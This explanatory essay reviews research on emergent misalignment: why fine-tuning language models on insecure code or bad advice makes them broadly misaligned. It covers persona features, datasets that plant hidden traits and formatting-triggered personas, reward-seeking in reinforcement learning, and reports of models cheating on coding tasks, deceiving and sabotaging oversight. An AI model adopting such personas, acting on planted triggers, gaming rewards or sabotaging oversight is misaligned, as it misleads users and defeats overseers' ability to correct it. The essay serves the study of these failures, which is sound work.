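Taken literally, the formula predicts far more misalignment than experiments have found. In the example, six programs are enough to make the malicious character almost certain. Betley and colleagues used 6,000, and GPT-4o still gave acceptable answers 80% of the time. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. The models then gave misaligned answers between 17% and 35% of the time. To reach 35% from prior odds of 1 to 999, each example would have to raise the odds of the malicious character by only about 0.12%. If each one raised them by 1%, the final odds would be more than 10²⁰ to 1.

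For the same reason, the effect of inoculation prompts becomes implausibly sensitive to small differences. If the likelihood ratio for each example is 1.001 instead of 1, 6,000 examples multiply the odds of the malicious character by about 400, raising its probability from 0.1% to 29%.

The order of training also clearly affects a model's answers, which it shouldn't if the model updates like a Bayesian. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a GPT-4o model that became misaligned after training on insecure code. Further training on just 120 examples of secure code reduced its rate of misaligned answers to zero. If every example counted as evidence, 120 secure programs could not outweigh thousands of insecure ones.

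One possible repair is to add a third character, such as a careless programmer who means no harm. This character predicts insecure code about as well as the malicious one, so the examples can't distinguish between them, and their relative odds stay the same as before fine-tuning. If the careless programmer was four times as probable beforehand, the malicious character ends up at 20% however many examples the model sees. That matches the figure for GPT-4o, but only because the prior odds can be chosen to fit any figure, and it doesn't help with the 120 examples.

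Training probably resembles Bayesian updating only loosely. Once the model gives the example answers a high probability, the loss is low and more examples of the same kind barely change the weights, while a new kind of example changes them a lot. The formula can therefore help predict the direction of a side effect but not much about its size. Marks and colleagues themselves consider the strict version somewhat too strong for the evidence. Evans describes the outcome as a mixture, in which the model still answers as the old helpful persona some of the time and as one of several misaligned personas the rest.

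### Bird names and biographies

The training data in the insecure-code experiments are themselves harmful, so the results could be explained as bad behavior spreading from one subject to others, without the model taking on a character. Two experiments that Betley, Cocola and colleagues published in December 2025 are harder to explain that way, because their training data contain nothing harmful.

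The first came about by accident. The training data consist of requests for the name of a bird, answered with 19th-century names that are no longer used. After fine-tuning, the model behaves in many ways as if it were living in that century. According to Evans, a member of the team, it names the electric telegraph when asked about a recent invention, sometimes writes in a period style and expresses dated views about gender. Marks and colleagues mention that it also gives the number of US states as 38. The bird names, the telegraph and the 38 states have little in common except that the same person in the 19th century might have talked about all of them. Evans warns that the effect appears in only some language models, and the team is still trying to find out why.

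The bird-name result is stronger evidence that the model places the conversation in an earlier period than that it takes on a personality. A model that merely treated the conversation as an old document would give the same answer about the telegraph. The result therefore supports the conditioning version of the view, which covers any hidden fact about where a text comes from, better than it supports a change of character in the everyday sense.

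In the second experiment, the researchers assembled about 90 facts that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. They wrote these as answers to harmless questions on topics such as favourite music and soup, and left out politics. Each fact is true of many people, and only the full set identifies Hitler. The fine-tuned model gives its name as Adolf Hitler and correctly names Hitler's mother. When asked about politics, it expresses Hitler's opinions and talks about reclaiming territory for Germany. A variation with about 70 facts also worked, and so did similar experiments with US presidents, including the earliest ones, about whom there is far less text online.

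This is perhaps the best single piece of evidence for the persona view. The model must already have connected these facts with Hitler during pre-training, and the training examples supply only enough of them to identify him. It is hard to see how else training on facts such as a favourite soup could lead a model to make territorial demands. The experiment was contrived, though. Evans says the team adjusted things a bit to get the effect and that it's unclear whether anything like it would happen by accident.

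In another version, the biographical facts made up 3% of an otherwise ordinary training set and were formatted slightly differently from the rest. The model then answered as Hitler when a question had that formatting and normally when it did not. The persona view is consistent with this if examples are evidence about who is speaking in a given context. But in that case the model has not replaced its usual character, and anyone testing it with ordinary questions would not see the Hitler persona.

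Data other than bird names can also produce a 19th-century persona. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, automated the search for datasets that change a model's behaviour in ways their content doesn't suggest. The datasets have about 150 questions and answers each, and many of them read like ordinary assistant training. The team used a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to search for eight target behaviours, including a 19th-century persona. Of the datasets that produced this persona in the small model, 85% also produced it in all five other Qwen and Llama models they tried. For datasets that led to advice in favour of drunk driving, the figure was 55%. Many models therefore seem to take on the persona easily. But the effects are often modest, and some disappear when the researchers train again on the same data. Most of the datasets also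 produced more than one of the target behaviours. The persona view can explain these datasets only if some character combines those behaviours, and there may be no such character.

A sharper test would use a model whose training text doesn't include the relevant kind of person. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model with 13 billion parameters trained only on text from before 1931. Nobody in that text wrote computer programs, so the model shouldn't have learned a malicious programmer persona, and the persona view predicts that training it on insecure code would have few side effects. Training it on misconduct that readers in 1930 would have recognised, such as a doctor recommending a poison, should still cause them. Insecure code might also have few side effects because the model is bad at programming, so a fair test would need examples of both kinds that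 the model can learn equally well.

The view also makes predictions about good behaviour. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, started with a "helpful-only" model, trained to help with any request. They fine-tuned versions of it to handle harassment and illegal activity safely, each according to a different ethical outlook. These models also became safer on kinds of harm that the researchers had filtered out of the training data. The version trained on consequentialist answers, which judge actions by their results, then agreed more with consequentialist beliefs than with deontological ones, which judge actions by duties and rules. A general increase in caution would explain the improvement in safety but not the preference for consequentialist beliefs.

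### Asking for the bad behaviour

Inoculation prompting puts the persona view to practical use. In 2025, Tan and colleagues and Wichers and colleagues used the idea behind the educational control in the insecure-code study to develop this way of training on flawed data. The developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leaves it out when the model is in use. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act, whereas praise for real bullying would teach the child to be a bully.

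Like the educational control, the method is good evidence for the persona view because it changes only the context of the answers. But the model may instead treat the instruction as a cue for insecure code, a less psychological explanation that a referee had already raised about the educational control.

Evans's later results give that explanation some support. After inoculation, the model looks almost fully aligned on basic test questions, but the misaligned answers return if a question resembles the original training examples, for instance by involving Python code. So the inoculated model has not simply kept its old character. Evans found the same leftover misalignment after diluting the bad data with good data and after further training on good data. The 120 examples that appeared to remove the misalignment from OpenAI's model may therefore have removed it only in the situations OpenAI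 tested.

A different kind of experiment separates learning about a character from copying its answers. In 2023 work described by Marks and colleagues, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but included no examples of Pangolin doing so. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, which is what one would expect if fine-tuning can teach facts about a character. The result doesn't show that a model draws the same kind of conclusion about a character from a few thousand flawed programs.

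### Persona features inside the model

If fine-tuning selects a character that the model learned in pre-training, the model's activations should show signs of it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for these signs in GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations as a sum of a few features from a very large set. Each feature has its own direction, and many correspond to something a person can recognise. They trained the autoencoder on activations recorded while GPT-4o processed a sample of its pre-training text, so that the features would reflect what the model had learned before it became an assistant.

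They then compared GPT-4o before and after training it on bad advice, in four steps:

1. They ran both versions on 44 questions and measured how much each of 2.1 million features rose.
2. They kept the 1,000 features that had risen most.
3. They steered the original model along each of these and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.
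4. They looked up which texts activate those ten most strongly.

One of the ten features controlled misalignment better than the rest. In pre-training text, it responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable people. OpenAI's examples include a German wartime pilot boasting about shooting at civilians, a scheming character in Harry Potter fan fiction and a man explaining a system for seducing women. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned models almost completely removed the misalignment caused by insecure code, but not that caused by bad legal advice.

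The reasoning model o3-mini also became broadly misaligned when the team trained it by reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, so Wang and colleagues infer that general misalignment must be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it. In the reasoning it wrote before answering, the original o3-mini often referred to its role as ChatGPT. The models rewarded for wrong answers sometimes named another character instead, such as a "bad boy persona", "AntiGPT" or "DAN", short for "Do Anything Now", a role that users had long assigned to chatbots to get round their rules.

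Evans advises against reading too much into a model's description of its new character as a "bad boy". Such remarks were occasional, and the misaligned answers often had a joking tone, so it was unclear how seriously to take them. The type of training data may affect this tone. Wang and colleagues note that models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more satirical or absurd answers than those trained on subtly wrong advice. If models infer a character from the advice, that would explain the difference, since absurd advice sounds like it comes from a joker and subtly bad advice from someone who means harm.

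Other researchers have found directions of this kind without a sparse autoencoder. Marks and colleagues cite 2025 work by Chen and colleagues on "persona vectors", which are directions for traits such as evil, flattery and making things up. Steering a model along one of these vectors produces the trait. Fine-tuning, instructions and examples in the prompt can all move a model along the same vectors. Marks and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning resembles conditioning. They also cite Lu and colleagues, who found a direction that separates the assistant from other characters. This direction already exists in pre-trained models, where it seems to represent helpful professionals.

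Vetter and colleagues repeated much of Wang's analysis on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and also asked where the features come from. They picked 126 features whose descriptions suggested a link with misalignment and steered the original models along each one. About 20% of them caused misalignment. The strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. Randomly chosen features that fine-tuning had shifted almost never had this effect, so disturbing the model doesn't by itself explain the result.

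Some of their other results fit this view less well. How far fine-tuning had moved a feature was unrelated to how much misalignment the feature could cause. In Qwen and Gemma 2, weakening the features that were best at causing misalignment did not consistently remove it from the fine-tuned models. The researchers could suppress misalignment just as well by strengthening features unrelated to villainy. Strengthening one for polite expressions of uncertainty cut Gemma 2's misalignment rate after training on bad medical advice from 27.5% to 1.25%. Suppressing misalignment by weakening a villainous feature is therefore weak evidence that the model had taken on a villainous character.

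To trace the features back to pre-training, Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated the features. The four models' training data are secret, so the researchers used an open collection that is probably similar. Near the top they found descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces.

They then fine-tuned models on this material, using lightly cleaned documents that strongly activate a feature as the assistant's answers and generating a matching user question for each. This caused little misalignment, with a highest rate of 4.6% in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. When GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same documents, the rate in Gemma 3 rose to 10.4%, with fewer than 10% of answers incoherent. Questions and answers inspired by random documents gave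 4.0%, so both the villainous content and its form matter. Wang and colleagues also found that human-written data caused broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the starting model was already slightly misaligned.

Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant's role, and that a short, well-formed answer does this more efficiently than a long web page. That seems reasonable, but the persona view alone doesn't imply it. The cleaned documents were also in the assistant's role, and villainous text in that role should suggest a villainous assistant no matter who wrote it. Perhaps training on a blog post in place of an answer mainly teaches the model to produce blog posts, as the models the team trained on uncleaned documents often did.

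The link between persona features and misalignment may depend on the fine-tuning method. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses a result by Drake and Eberstadt, who trained a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code in two ways. Low-rank adaptation moved the model's activations towards a persona direction, but training all the weights on the same data did not. The paper also describes a run in which the experimenters trained all the weights while steering the model away from the persona direction. Broad misalignment rose from about 24% to about 51%, whereas steering by the same amount in a random direction lowered it. The proposed explanation is that training overcompensates for the steering. Vetter and colleagues used only low-rank adaptation, so their results may not carry over to fully fine-tuned models.

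### How much the character explains

Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is. At one extreme, the model may be like an operating system that runs the assistant and has no aims of its own. At the other, it may be an alien creature that wears the assistant as a mask. In between, the model might have learned a simple rule for switching characters. Suppose it can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, and a developer trains it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches to Bob, the system misleads its users although neither character is dishonest, and studying the characters would not reveal the problem.

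One of Marks and colleagues' own experiments counts against the pure operating-system picture. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads meant a probability puzzle, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The model had to continue the user's message rather than reply as the assistant. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many such pairs of tasks, the pre-trained version of the same model usually gave each outcome a probability of about 50%. The assistant's preferences had somehow got into text that the assistant wasn't writing. The researchers suggest that the assistant's traits may leak into everything the model writes, but they accept that the model no longer just predicts text.

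They have a similar worry about the evidence from activations. If features left over from pre-training are easier to interpret than those created by assistant training, researchers would mostly find the older features and overestimate how much models reuse. New features seem to be rare (under 1% in one study they cite), but that could change as developers do more training after pre-training.

The view is also hard to refute. Marks and colleagues count an assistant's human-like statements as evidence for it, but attribute behaviour no person would show, such as denying that 3 + 5 = 8 and then apologising, to the model's limited skill at playing the part. Both judgements may be right, but together they leave few observations that could count against the view. Experiments on cheating are hard to use as a test for a similar reason. Evans describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model learned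 to cheat on coding tasks and became broadly misaligned, even trying to sabotage safety research. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks and found more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. Either result fits some character, a thoroughly bad one in the first case and a mere cheat in the second, and the view doesn't predict which result to expect.

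This view also does not predict how unified the new character will be, as *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out. Costa and Vicente argue that fine-tuning on harmful data also damages the model's ability to keep characters separate.

The clearest exception is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. Evans's team gave one model a liking for owls, had it generate sequences of numbers and fine-tuned a second model on the numbers alone. The second model then preferred owls about 60% of the time. This happened when both models derived from the same original, but not when, for example, one was a GPT model and the other a Llama. If the second model had inferred an owl-loving character from the numbers, a Llama should have been able to do so too. Evans remarks that a person who came to love owls would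 not start choosing different numbers. At least some side effects must therefore come from how a particular network stores its knowledge, whatever character its answers suggest.

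## The view that a broad change is easier to learn than a narrow one

Many changes to a model's weights would make the training answers more probable. A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, or it could learn to be harmful in general. The examples are all about medicine, so they are consistent with both. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* that training settles on the general change because it is more efficient and more stable. Their explanation is based on the network's weights and doesn't require the model to infer anything about who is speaking.

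### Efficiency and stability

Suppose fine-tuning has changed the weights by some amount Δ. The size of the change is its norm ‖Δ‖, the square root of the sum of the squares of all the individual changes. Efficiency means reaching a low loss with a small norm. To measure it, the researchers scale the learned change up or down by a factor α and compute the loss on the training examples each time:

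L(α) = loss of the model with weights W + αΔ.

Plotting this loss against α‖Δ‖ for two solutions shows which one fits the data better at a given size of weight change. The size matters because training starts from the existing weights and moves in small steps, so it tends to reach nearby solutions before distant ones.

Stability means that the loss rises slowly when something disturbs the solution. If x is the learned change and y is a random change at right angles to it, the disturbed version is

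x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + ε y.

When the noise y is as long as the solution x, the noisy solution x′ has that length too, so the noise changes the solution's direction but not its size. At ε = 0.6, for example, x′ keeps 80% of x and adds noise 60% as long as x. Training is also noisy because each step uses only a few examples, so a solution that works only at one exact setting is hard to find and keep.

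### Forcing a model to stay narrow

The comparison requires a model that has learned the narrow solution, which was difficult to produce. The group already had data that reliably cause broad misalignment, introduced in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025). These data are narrowly harmful examples, including bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. Models trained on them gave coherent answers 99% of the time, compared with 67% in earlier work. Broad misalignment appeared even in models with only 0.5 billion parameters, and a single rank-1 LoRA adapter was enough to cause it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, such an adapter has 8,192 trainable numbers.

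*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a research update by Soligo and Turner, describes the next step. They had GPT-4o write medical questions, each with a good and a bad answer, covering 12 topics with ten subtopics each. They trained a model on ten of the topics and tested it on new questions from all 12. After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 bad answers, the model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

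Mixing in good advice on other subjects, to show the model where the bad behaviour should stop, didn't work. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad advice. Diluting the bad advice 1:12 reduced general misalignment to 0%, but the model then hardly learned the medical task either.

What did work was a direct penalty on changes elsewhere. For each medical example, GPT-4o wrote a parallel one on another subject, such as finance, with a structure as similar as possible. During training, the researchers minimised the sum

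loss on bad medical advice + λ × KL divergence from the starting model on the other subjects,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. They calculated the divergence on a mixture of correct and incorrect answers. The most effective narrow steering vector needed a λ of a million.

| Training data and method | Bad advice on medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
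| Bad medical advice only | about 60% | about 40% |
| Bad medical advice diluted 1:12 with good advice on other subjects | under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice with a strong KL penalty | up to 65% | 0% |

A model can learn the broad solution too weakly for it to show in its answers, and so score 0% on general questions. Some models trained with a weaker penalty scored 0% at first but became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the learned change. The comparison therefore uses only models trained with a penalty strong enough that scaling doesn't bring out the misalignment.

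Soligo and Turner also produced narrow models by training repeatedly on very few examples. About four examples worked for a rank-1 adapter and 15 to 25 for a rank-32 one. However, these models gave bad medical advice much less often, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin. With five examples, the rank-1 adapter sometimes became broadly misaligned.

### Comparing the two solutions

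The researchers trained a narrow and a broad version of three kinds of change: a steering vector (a learned direction added to the activations), a rank-1 adapter and a rank-32 adapter. All three acted on layer 24 of a 48-layer model. In each pair, the broad version had a lower loss on the medical training data, even when each version was scaled to its best size. That size was typically smaller for the broad version. When the researchers added noise, the narrow version's loss rose faster in every pair.

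The researchers then continued training the narrow models on the bad medical advice without the KL penalty. Both the steering vectors and the adapters reverted to the broad solution, and the models became generally misaligned. Training a broadly misaligned model with the penalty eventually made its misalignment narrow, but this result is less informative because a strong enough penalty should do that to almost any model.

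"Efficient" here refers only to the size of the change to the weights, which is smaller for the broad solution. Measured by KL divergence, the broad solution moves the model's answers about twice as far from the starting model's as the narrow one does, on both medical and general questions. If training favoured the smallest change in the model's answers, it would presumably have produced the narrow solution.

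A commenter on the research update raised the concern that the KL penalty itself may explain the narrow models' higher loss. I think this should worry any reader of these results.

 

Adding a penalty to the training loss normally makes the model do worse on the original loss, so a narrow model trained this way may be worse than other narrow models could be. The reversion experiment partly addresses this objection. Once the penalty was removed, further training could have improved the narrow solution while keeping it narrow, but the model moved to the broad one instead. This shows only that training leads to the broad solution from that starting point. A better narrow solution may exist that training doesn't easily reach.

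The efficiency and stability measures may also overlap. The stability test adds noise in proportion to the size of the learned change, so a narrow solution with a larger norm receives more noise in absolute terms. Its lower efficiency could therefore cause some of its instability.

Other experiments give the view some support. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested 29 learning schedules, which control how fast the weights change during training, on one model and one subject. None improved alignment on other subjects while keeping training loss similar or lower. If a narrow solution were as easy to find as the broad one, at least one schedule might have led to it.

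FAR.AI's *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* offers weaker evidence. It proposes that misalignment spreads because training has limited room to change the model. After training on insecure code, misalignment was low at small LoRA ranks, peaked at ranks of around 50 and then fell. This would make sense if small adapters barely learn the task and large ones have room for a narrower solution. But the overall rate was only about 2%, and most of the effect came from two questions, one about the model's wish and one about making money quickly. Limited room also can't be the whole cause, because GPT-4.1's alignment score fell by half when Costa and Vicente trained all its weights.

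### Why a condition makes the task harder

A model that is harmful only about medicine has to learn the same harmful behaviour as a generally harmful model, and also how to tell whether a question is medical. In the discussion of the research update, one of the researchers suggested that even rare mistakes in telling this could raise the training loss a lot, since the loss becomes very large when the model assigns the training answer a probability near zero.

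Suppose a single word makes an answer bad advice. The generally harmful model gives that word a probability of 80% on every medical question, for an average loss of 0.22. The narrow model gives it 85% on 98% of the questions, but misclassifies the other 2% as non-medical and gives the word only 0.01% there. The narrow model's average probability is higher, at 83%, but its average loss is also higher, at 0.34, and more than half of that loss comes from the misclassified 2%.

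Another commenter doubted that the test would give wrong results, arguing that language models are very good at telling whether a question is medical. When in doubt, they could lean towards yes, and that wouldn't lead them to invite Hitler to dinner. A third commenter replied that the model only has to be slightly unsure. Jaw pain might be a medical problem or a dental one, so a model that is 95% confident it's medical has to hedge its answer accordingly, while a generally harmful model never has to. The commenter called this a hypothesis and suggested checking whether narrow models are less confident in their bad advice when a question is less clearly medical.

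The reply explains why bad advice might spread from medicine to dentistry, but it is less convincing for questions that no one would mistake for medical ones. Assigning a 95% probability to a question being medical adds only about 0.05 to the loss. A model could avoid even that increase by treating anything close to medicine as medical, and this would not explain why it says that AIs should rule the world.

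One result from the persona experiments fits the idea that a narrow change is harder to learn when its condition is unclear. The model trained on specially formatted facts about Hitler took on that persona mainly when a question had the same formatting. A formatting marker is either present or absent, so the model should rarely misjudge whether it's there. It's less clear which questions count as medical, and when a model was trained on bad medical advice mixed with good advice on other topics, the change wasn't limited to medical questions. However, the two experiments differ in many other ways, so a fair test would use the same bad advice with and without a marker.

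The mixing experiment is also hard to explain by loss alone. When five sixths of the examples are good advice on other subjects, a generally harmful model predicts most of the training data badly, so the narrow solution should have the lower loss. Perhaps the model learned something in between, giving good answers on subjects like those in the mixture and harmful answers elsewhere. The training losses for that experiment would help to test this.

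Some commenters argued more generally that models learn simple rules sooner. A complicated rule has many poor versions, such as one with a bad test for medical questions, and training has to get past them before the rule performs well. In one commenter's experience, changing a model's personality takes less data and training than teaching it an arbitrary condition, such as giving good answers only when the user provides a password. The same commenter pointed out that GPT-4o wrote all the bad advice under one short instruction, which asked for it to be subtle, narrow and plausible. A model may find it easier to learn to behave as if under a short instruction than under a longer one with an exception.

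All these arguments assume that the model already treats bad medical advice and a wish for world domination as parts of the same thing. One commenter objected that this assumption itself needs explaining, since training a child to punch doctors wouldn't obviously make the child kick cats and trample flowers. Others replied that it probably would, and that far more people in the pre-training text do all such things or none of them than do an odd mix of them. Soligo and Turner accept that their results leave the question open. The later paper by Soligo and colleagues adds that the general solution is more influential than the narrow one in the pre-training distribution, which suggests that the model learned the underlying concept during pre-training.

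This makes the view easier to reconcile with the persona view. If the pre-trained model already contains a villainous persona, that would explain why general harmfulness is easy to learn, and efficiency would explain why training makes use of the persona. In the discussion, one of the researchers described the concepts already built into a chat model as much the same as personas. But a change can be easy to learn without corresponding to any recognisable character, so evidence of efficiency isn't by itself evidence of a persona.

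### One misalignment direction or several

If general harmfulness is a single easy target, models trained on different harmful data should all move towards it. Soligo, Turner and two colleagues reported in 2025 that they do. They extracted a direction from each misaligned model by subtracting its average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned ones, then compared the directions using cosine similarity:

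cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The similarity is 1 when two directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report that most of the similarities were above 0.8. They then tested the claim on a wider range of data.

Li and colleagues suspected that the original datasets were too similar. The medical, financial and sports examples are requests for advice, and the insecure-code examples are programming tasks. To separate format from content, they also rewrote some of the advice and chat data as code. A question about the model's favourite music, for example, became a request for a function that returns it. They compared the directions at every layer of two models, Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

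| Model | Training data compared | Formats | Mean similarity | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical and financial advice | Both advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | Advice and code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | Advice and code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular aesthetic tastes | Advice and chat | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
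| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | Advice and code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic tastes as code | Advice and code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

The similarities remain high between datasets in advice or chat format, even when one is harmful and the other merely expresses odd tastes. They mostly disappear when the formats differ. The clearest case is the aesthetic data, whose similarity to the medical data fell from 0.80 to −0.12 when only its format changed.

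Medical advice rewritten as code still has a similarity of 0.46 with the original. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions usually have a similarity within about 0.03 of zero, so 0.46 and even 0.18 suggest that the models share something. However, activations aren't random, and chance similarities between them can be higher.

The low values could also be partly due to how the directions are extracted. An average difference includes every way the two sets of answers differ, such as whether they contain code, as well as any difference in harmfulness. Code-format data also caused about half as much misalignment as advice-format data with the same content, which may make the misaligned part harder to isolate. So other differences could hide a harmful component that two models share.

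Removing a direction tests more directly whether it has the same effect in two models. Li and colleagues trained Olmo on bad medical advice, and it then gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing this model's own misalignment direction cut the rate to 1.30%, but removing the one found in a version of Olmo trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%. If both directions represented general harmfulness, removing either should have reduced the rate.

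It is unclear why the model became worse, since removing a direction nearly at right angles to its own might be expected to change little. Perhaps the insecure-code model's direction includes something that suppressed harmful answers in the medical model. Comparing this with the removal of random directions would show whether the increase has anything to do with insecure code. The result comes from one model and one pair of datasets, and the starting rate was low, but it shows that a direction found in one misaligned model can't be relied on to repair another.

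OpenAI's "toxic persona" feature had a similar limit, since subtracting it worked for insecure code but not for bad legal advice.

The evidence therefore supports only a weaker version of the claim that there is a single misalignment direction: models trained on different advice or chat data move in much the same direction, but models trained on code often don't. The narrow-versus-broad experiment doesn't depend on the stronger claim, because a broad solution could be easier to learn than a narrow one for every dataset even if the broad solutions differ. But these differences make it harder to describe what the models learn as simply "be harmful". The change seems to be broad in subject but still partly tied to the format of the training data, so training can leave the change dependent on some conditions even when no penalty enforces them.

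### Broad strategies in reinforcement learning

A similar argument applies to reinforcement learning. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* predicts which patterns of thought will spread during training based on how much each pattern leads to behaviour that gets it selected and how likely it was to begin with. A pattern that helps on many kinds of task has more chances to be selected than one that helps on a single kind.

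*Physics of RL* turns this into a mathematical toy model. It divides a model's attempts at a task into two groups. In one, the model reasons about how its work will be graded and tries to get a high reward, which the essay calls reward-seeking. In the other, it uses a skill specific to the task. Both approaches can improve with practice up to the same limit, and the more often the model uses one of them, the faster it improves. The equations resemble replicator dynamics, a standard description of how competing types spread in a population. In its simplest form, the share p of attempts that use reward-seeking changes at the rate

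dp/dt = p(1 − p)(s₁ − s₂),

where s₁ is the average reward from reward-seeking and s₂ the average reward from the task-specific skill. As long as reward-seeking earns more, its odds keep growing. Once the task-specific skill catches up, they stop.

The number of training environments (kinds of task) matters because learning in one can carry over to others. Suppose reward-seeking starts at odds of 1 to 10,000, and in a single environment its odds grow 100-fold before the task-specific skill catches up. It then ends at 1 to 100, which is still rare. If there is a second, similar environment, and reward-seeking carries over fully between the two while task-specific skills don't carry over at all, training in each environment strengthens reward-seeking in both. Its odds grow 10,000-fold, so it accounts for half of all attempts. With a third such environment, the odds reach 100 to 1.

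The essay's simulations allow for partial transfer and for differences between environments. Reward-seeking still becomes more common as the variety of environments increases, provided that it gets more reward on average at the start and transfers at least as well as the task-specific skills. The rarer it is initially, the more environments are needed for it to become common, and this threshold is close to a straight line on a log-log plot.

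The argument depends heavily on those two conditions, and it isn't obvious that they hold in real training. A commenter noted that motives specific to a context might make the best strategies easier to find and learn. Another wanted the essay's model to include how hard a skill is to learn, since reward-seeking may be of little use if the AI has to master each task anyway. The division into two groups is also crude, because an ability such as arithmetic carries over widely and has nothing to do with seeking reward. The essay calls several of its assumptions unrealistic and proposes testing them on small language models where researchers can measure the advantage and transfer of each strategy. It also cites cases where reward-seeking reasoning emerged during real training, though these don't show that variety caused it.

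In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues published a more formal framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. Their Trait Selection Decomposition quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they checked it empirically across several kinds of reinforcement learning. They argue that such measurements give researchers a common basis for testing claims about how traits spread, which have so far been mostly qualitative. The toy model's link between variety and reward-seeking is one claim that needs such a test.

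Variety in the training data should prevent a side effect only if the broad behaviour does badly on some of the data. This explains the apparent conflict between the toy model's prediction and the medical experiment, in which material on other subjects kept the model narrow. The medical model was penalised for changing its answers about finance. Being generally harmful would change those answers, so the penalty pushed the model towards the narrow solution. In the toy model, adding more environments strengthens reward seeking, because seeking reward can do well in every environment that gives rewards.

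## The view that change spreads to similar prompts

A third explanation is that side effects are ordinary generalisation. When a network learns a new answer to one prompt, its answers to other prompts also change, most of all for prompts it represents similarly. A model trained on bad medical advice would then give bad financial advice because it handles the two kinds of question similarly. This explanation starts from what a single training step does to the weights, and it doesn't require the model to adopt a new character or training to favour a general solution.

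### One training step

Let g(x, y) be the gradient of log p(y | x). This is a list that gives, for every weight in the model, how fast the log-probability of answer y to prompt x rises as that weight increases. A training step of size h on the example (x, y) adds h × g(x, y) to the weights. To find the effect on some other answer y′ to another prompt x′, multiply the change in each weight by that answer's own gradient and add up the results:

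change in log p(y′ | x′) ≈ h g(x, y) · g(x′, y′).

Training on the first answer makes the second more probable if this inner product is positive and less probable if it is negative. If it is zero, the second answer's probability does not change. Ren (2025) derives a version of this rule in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* and shows that the error shrinks with the square of h, so the rule is accurate for one small step. Over a long run the gradients change, so they have to be recalculated along the way.

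A toy model shows how the rule works. Suppose a model can give only a good or a harmful answer to each question, and the probability of the harmful one is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−s), where s = −4.6 + a × (asks for advice) + b × (about medicine).

Each bracket is 1 if the description fits the question and 0 if it doesn't. The weights a and b start at zero, so every question starts with a 1% chance of a harmful answer. The gradient of log p with respect to each weight is 1 − p if that weight's feature is present and 0 if it isn't.

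One training step of size 0.5 on a harmful answer to a request for medical advice raises the log-probability of a harmful answer to that request by about 0.5 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 2 = 0.98. For a question about investments, the log-probability of a harmful answer rises by half as much, 0.49, because the question shares only the advice feature with the medical request. For a request to translate a sentence, which has neither feature, it doesn't change.

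| Probability of a harmful answer | Before training | After one step | When the trained question reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice (trained) | 1% | 2.6% | 90% |
| Investment advice (untrained) | 1% | 1.6% | 23% |
| Translation (untrained) | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The last column shows the results after training continues until a and b both reach 3.4. Nearly a quarter of the answers about investments are now harmful, even though no training example mentioned investments.

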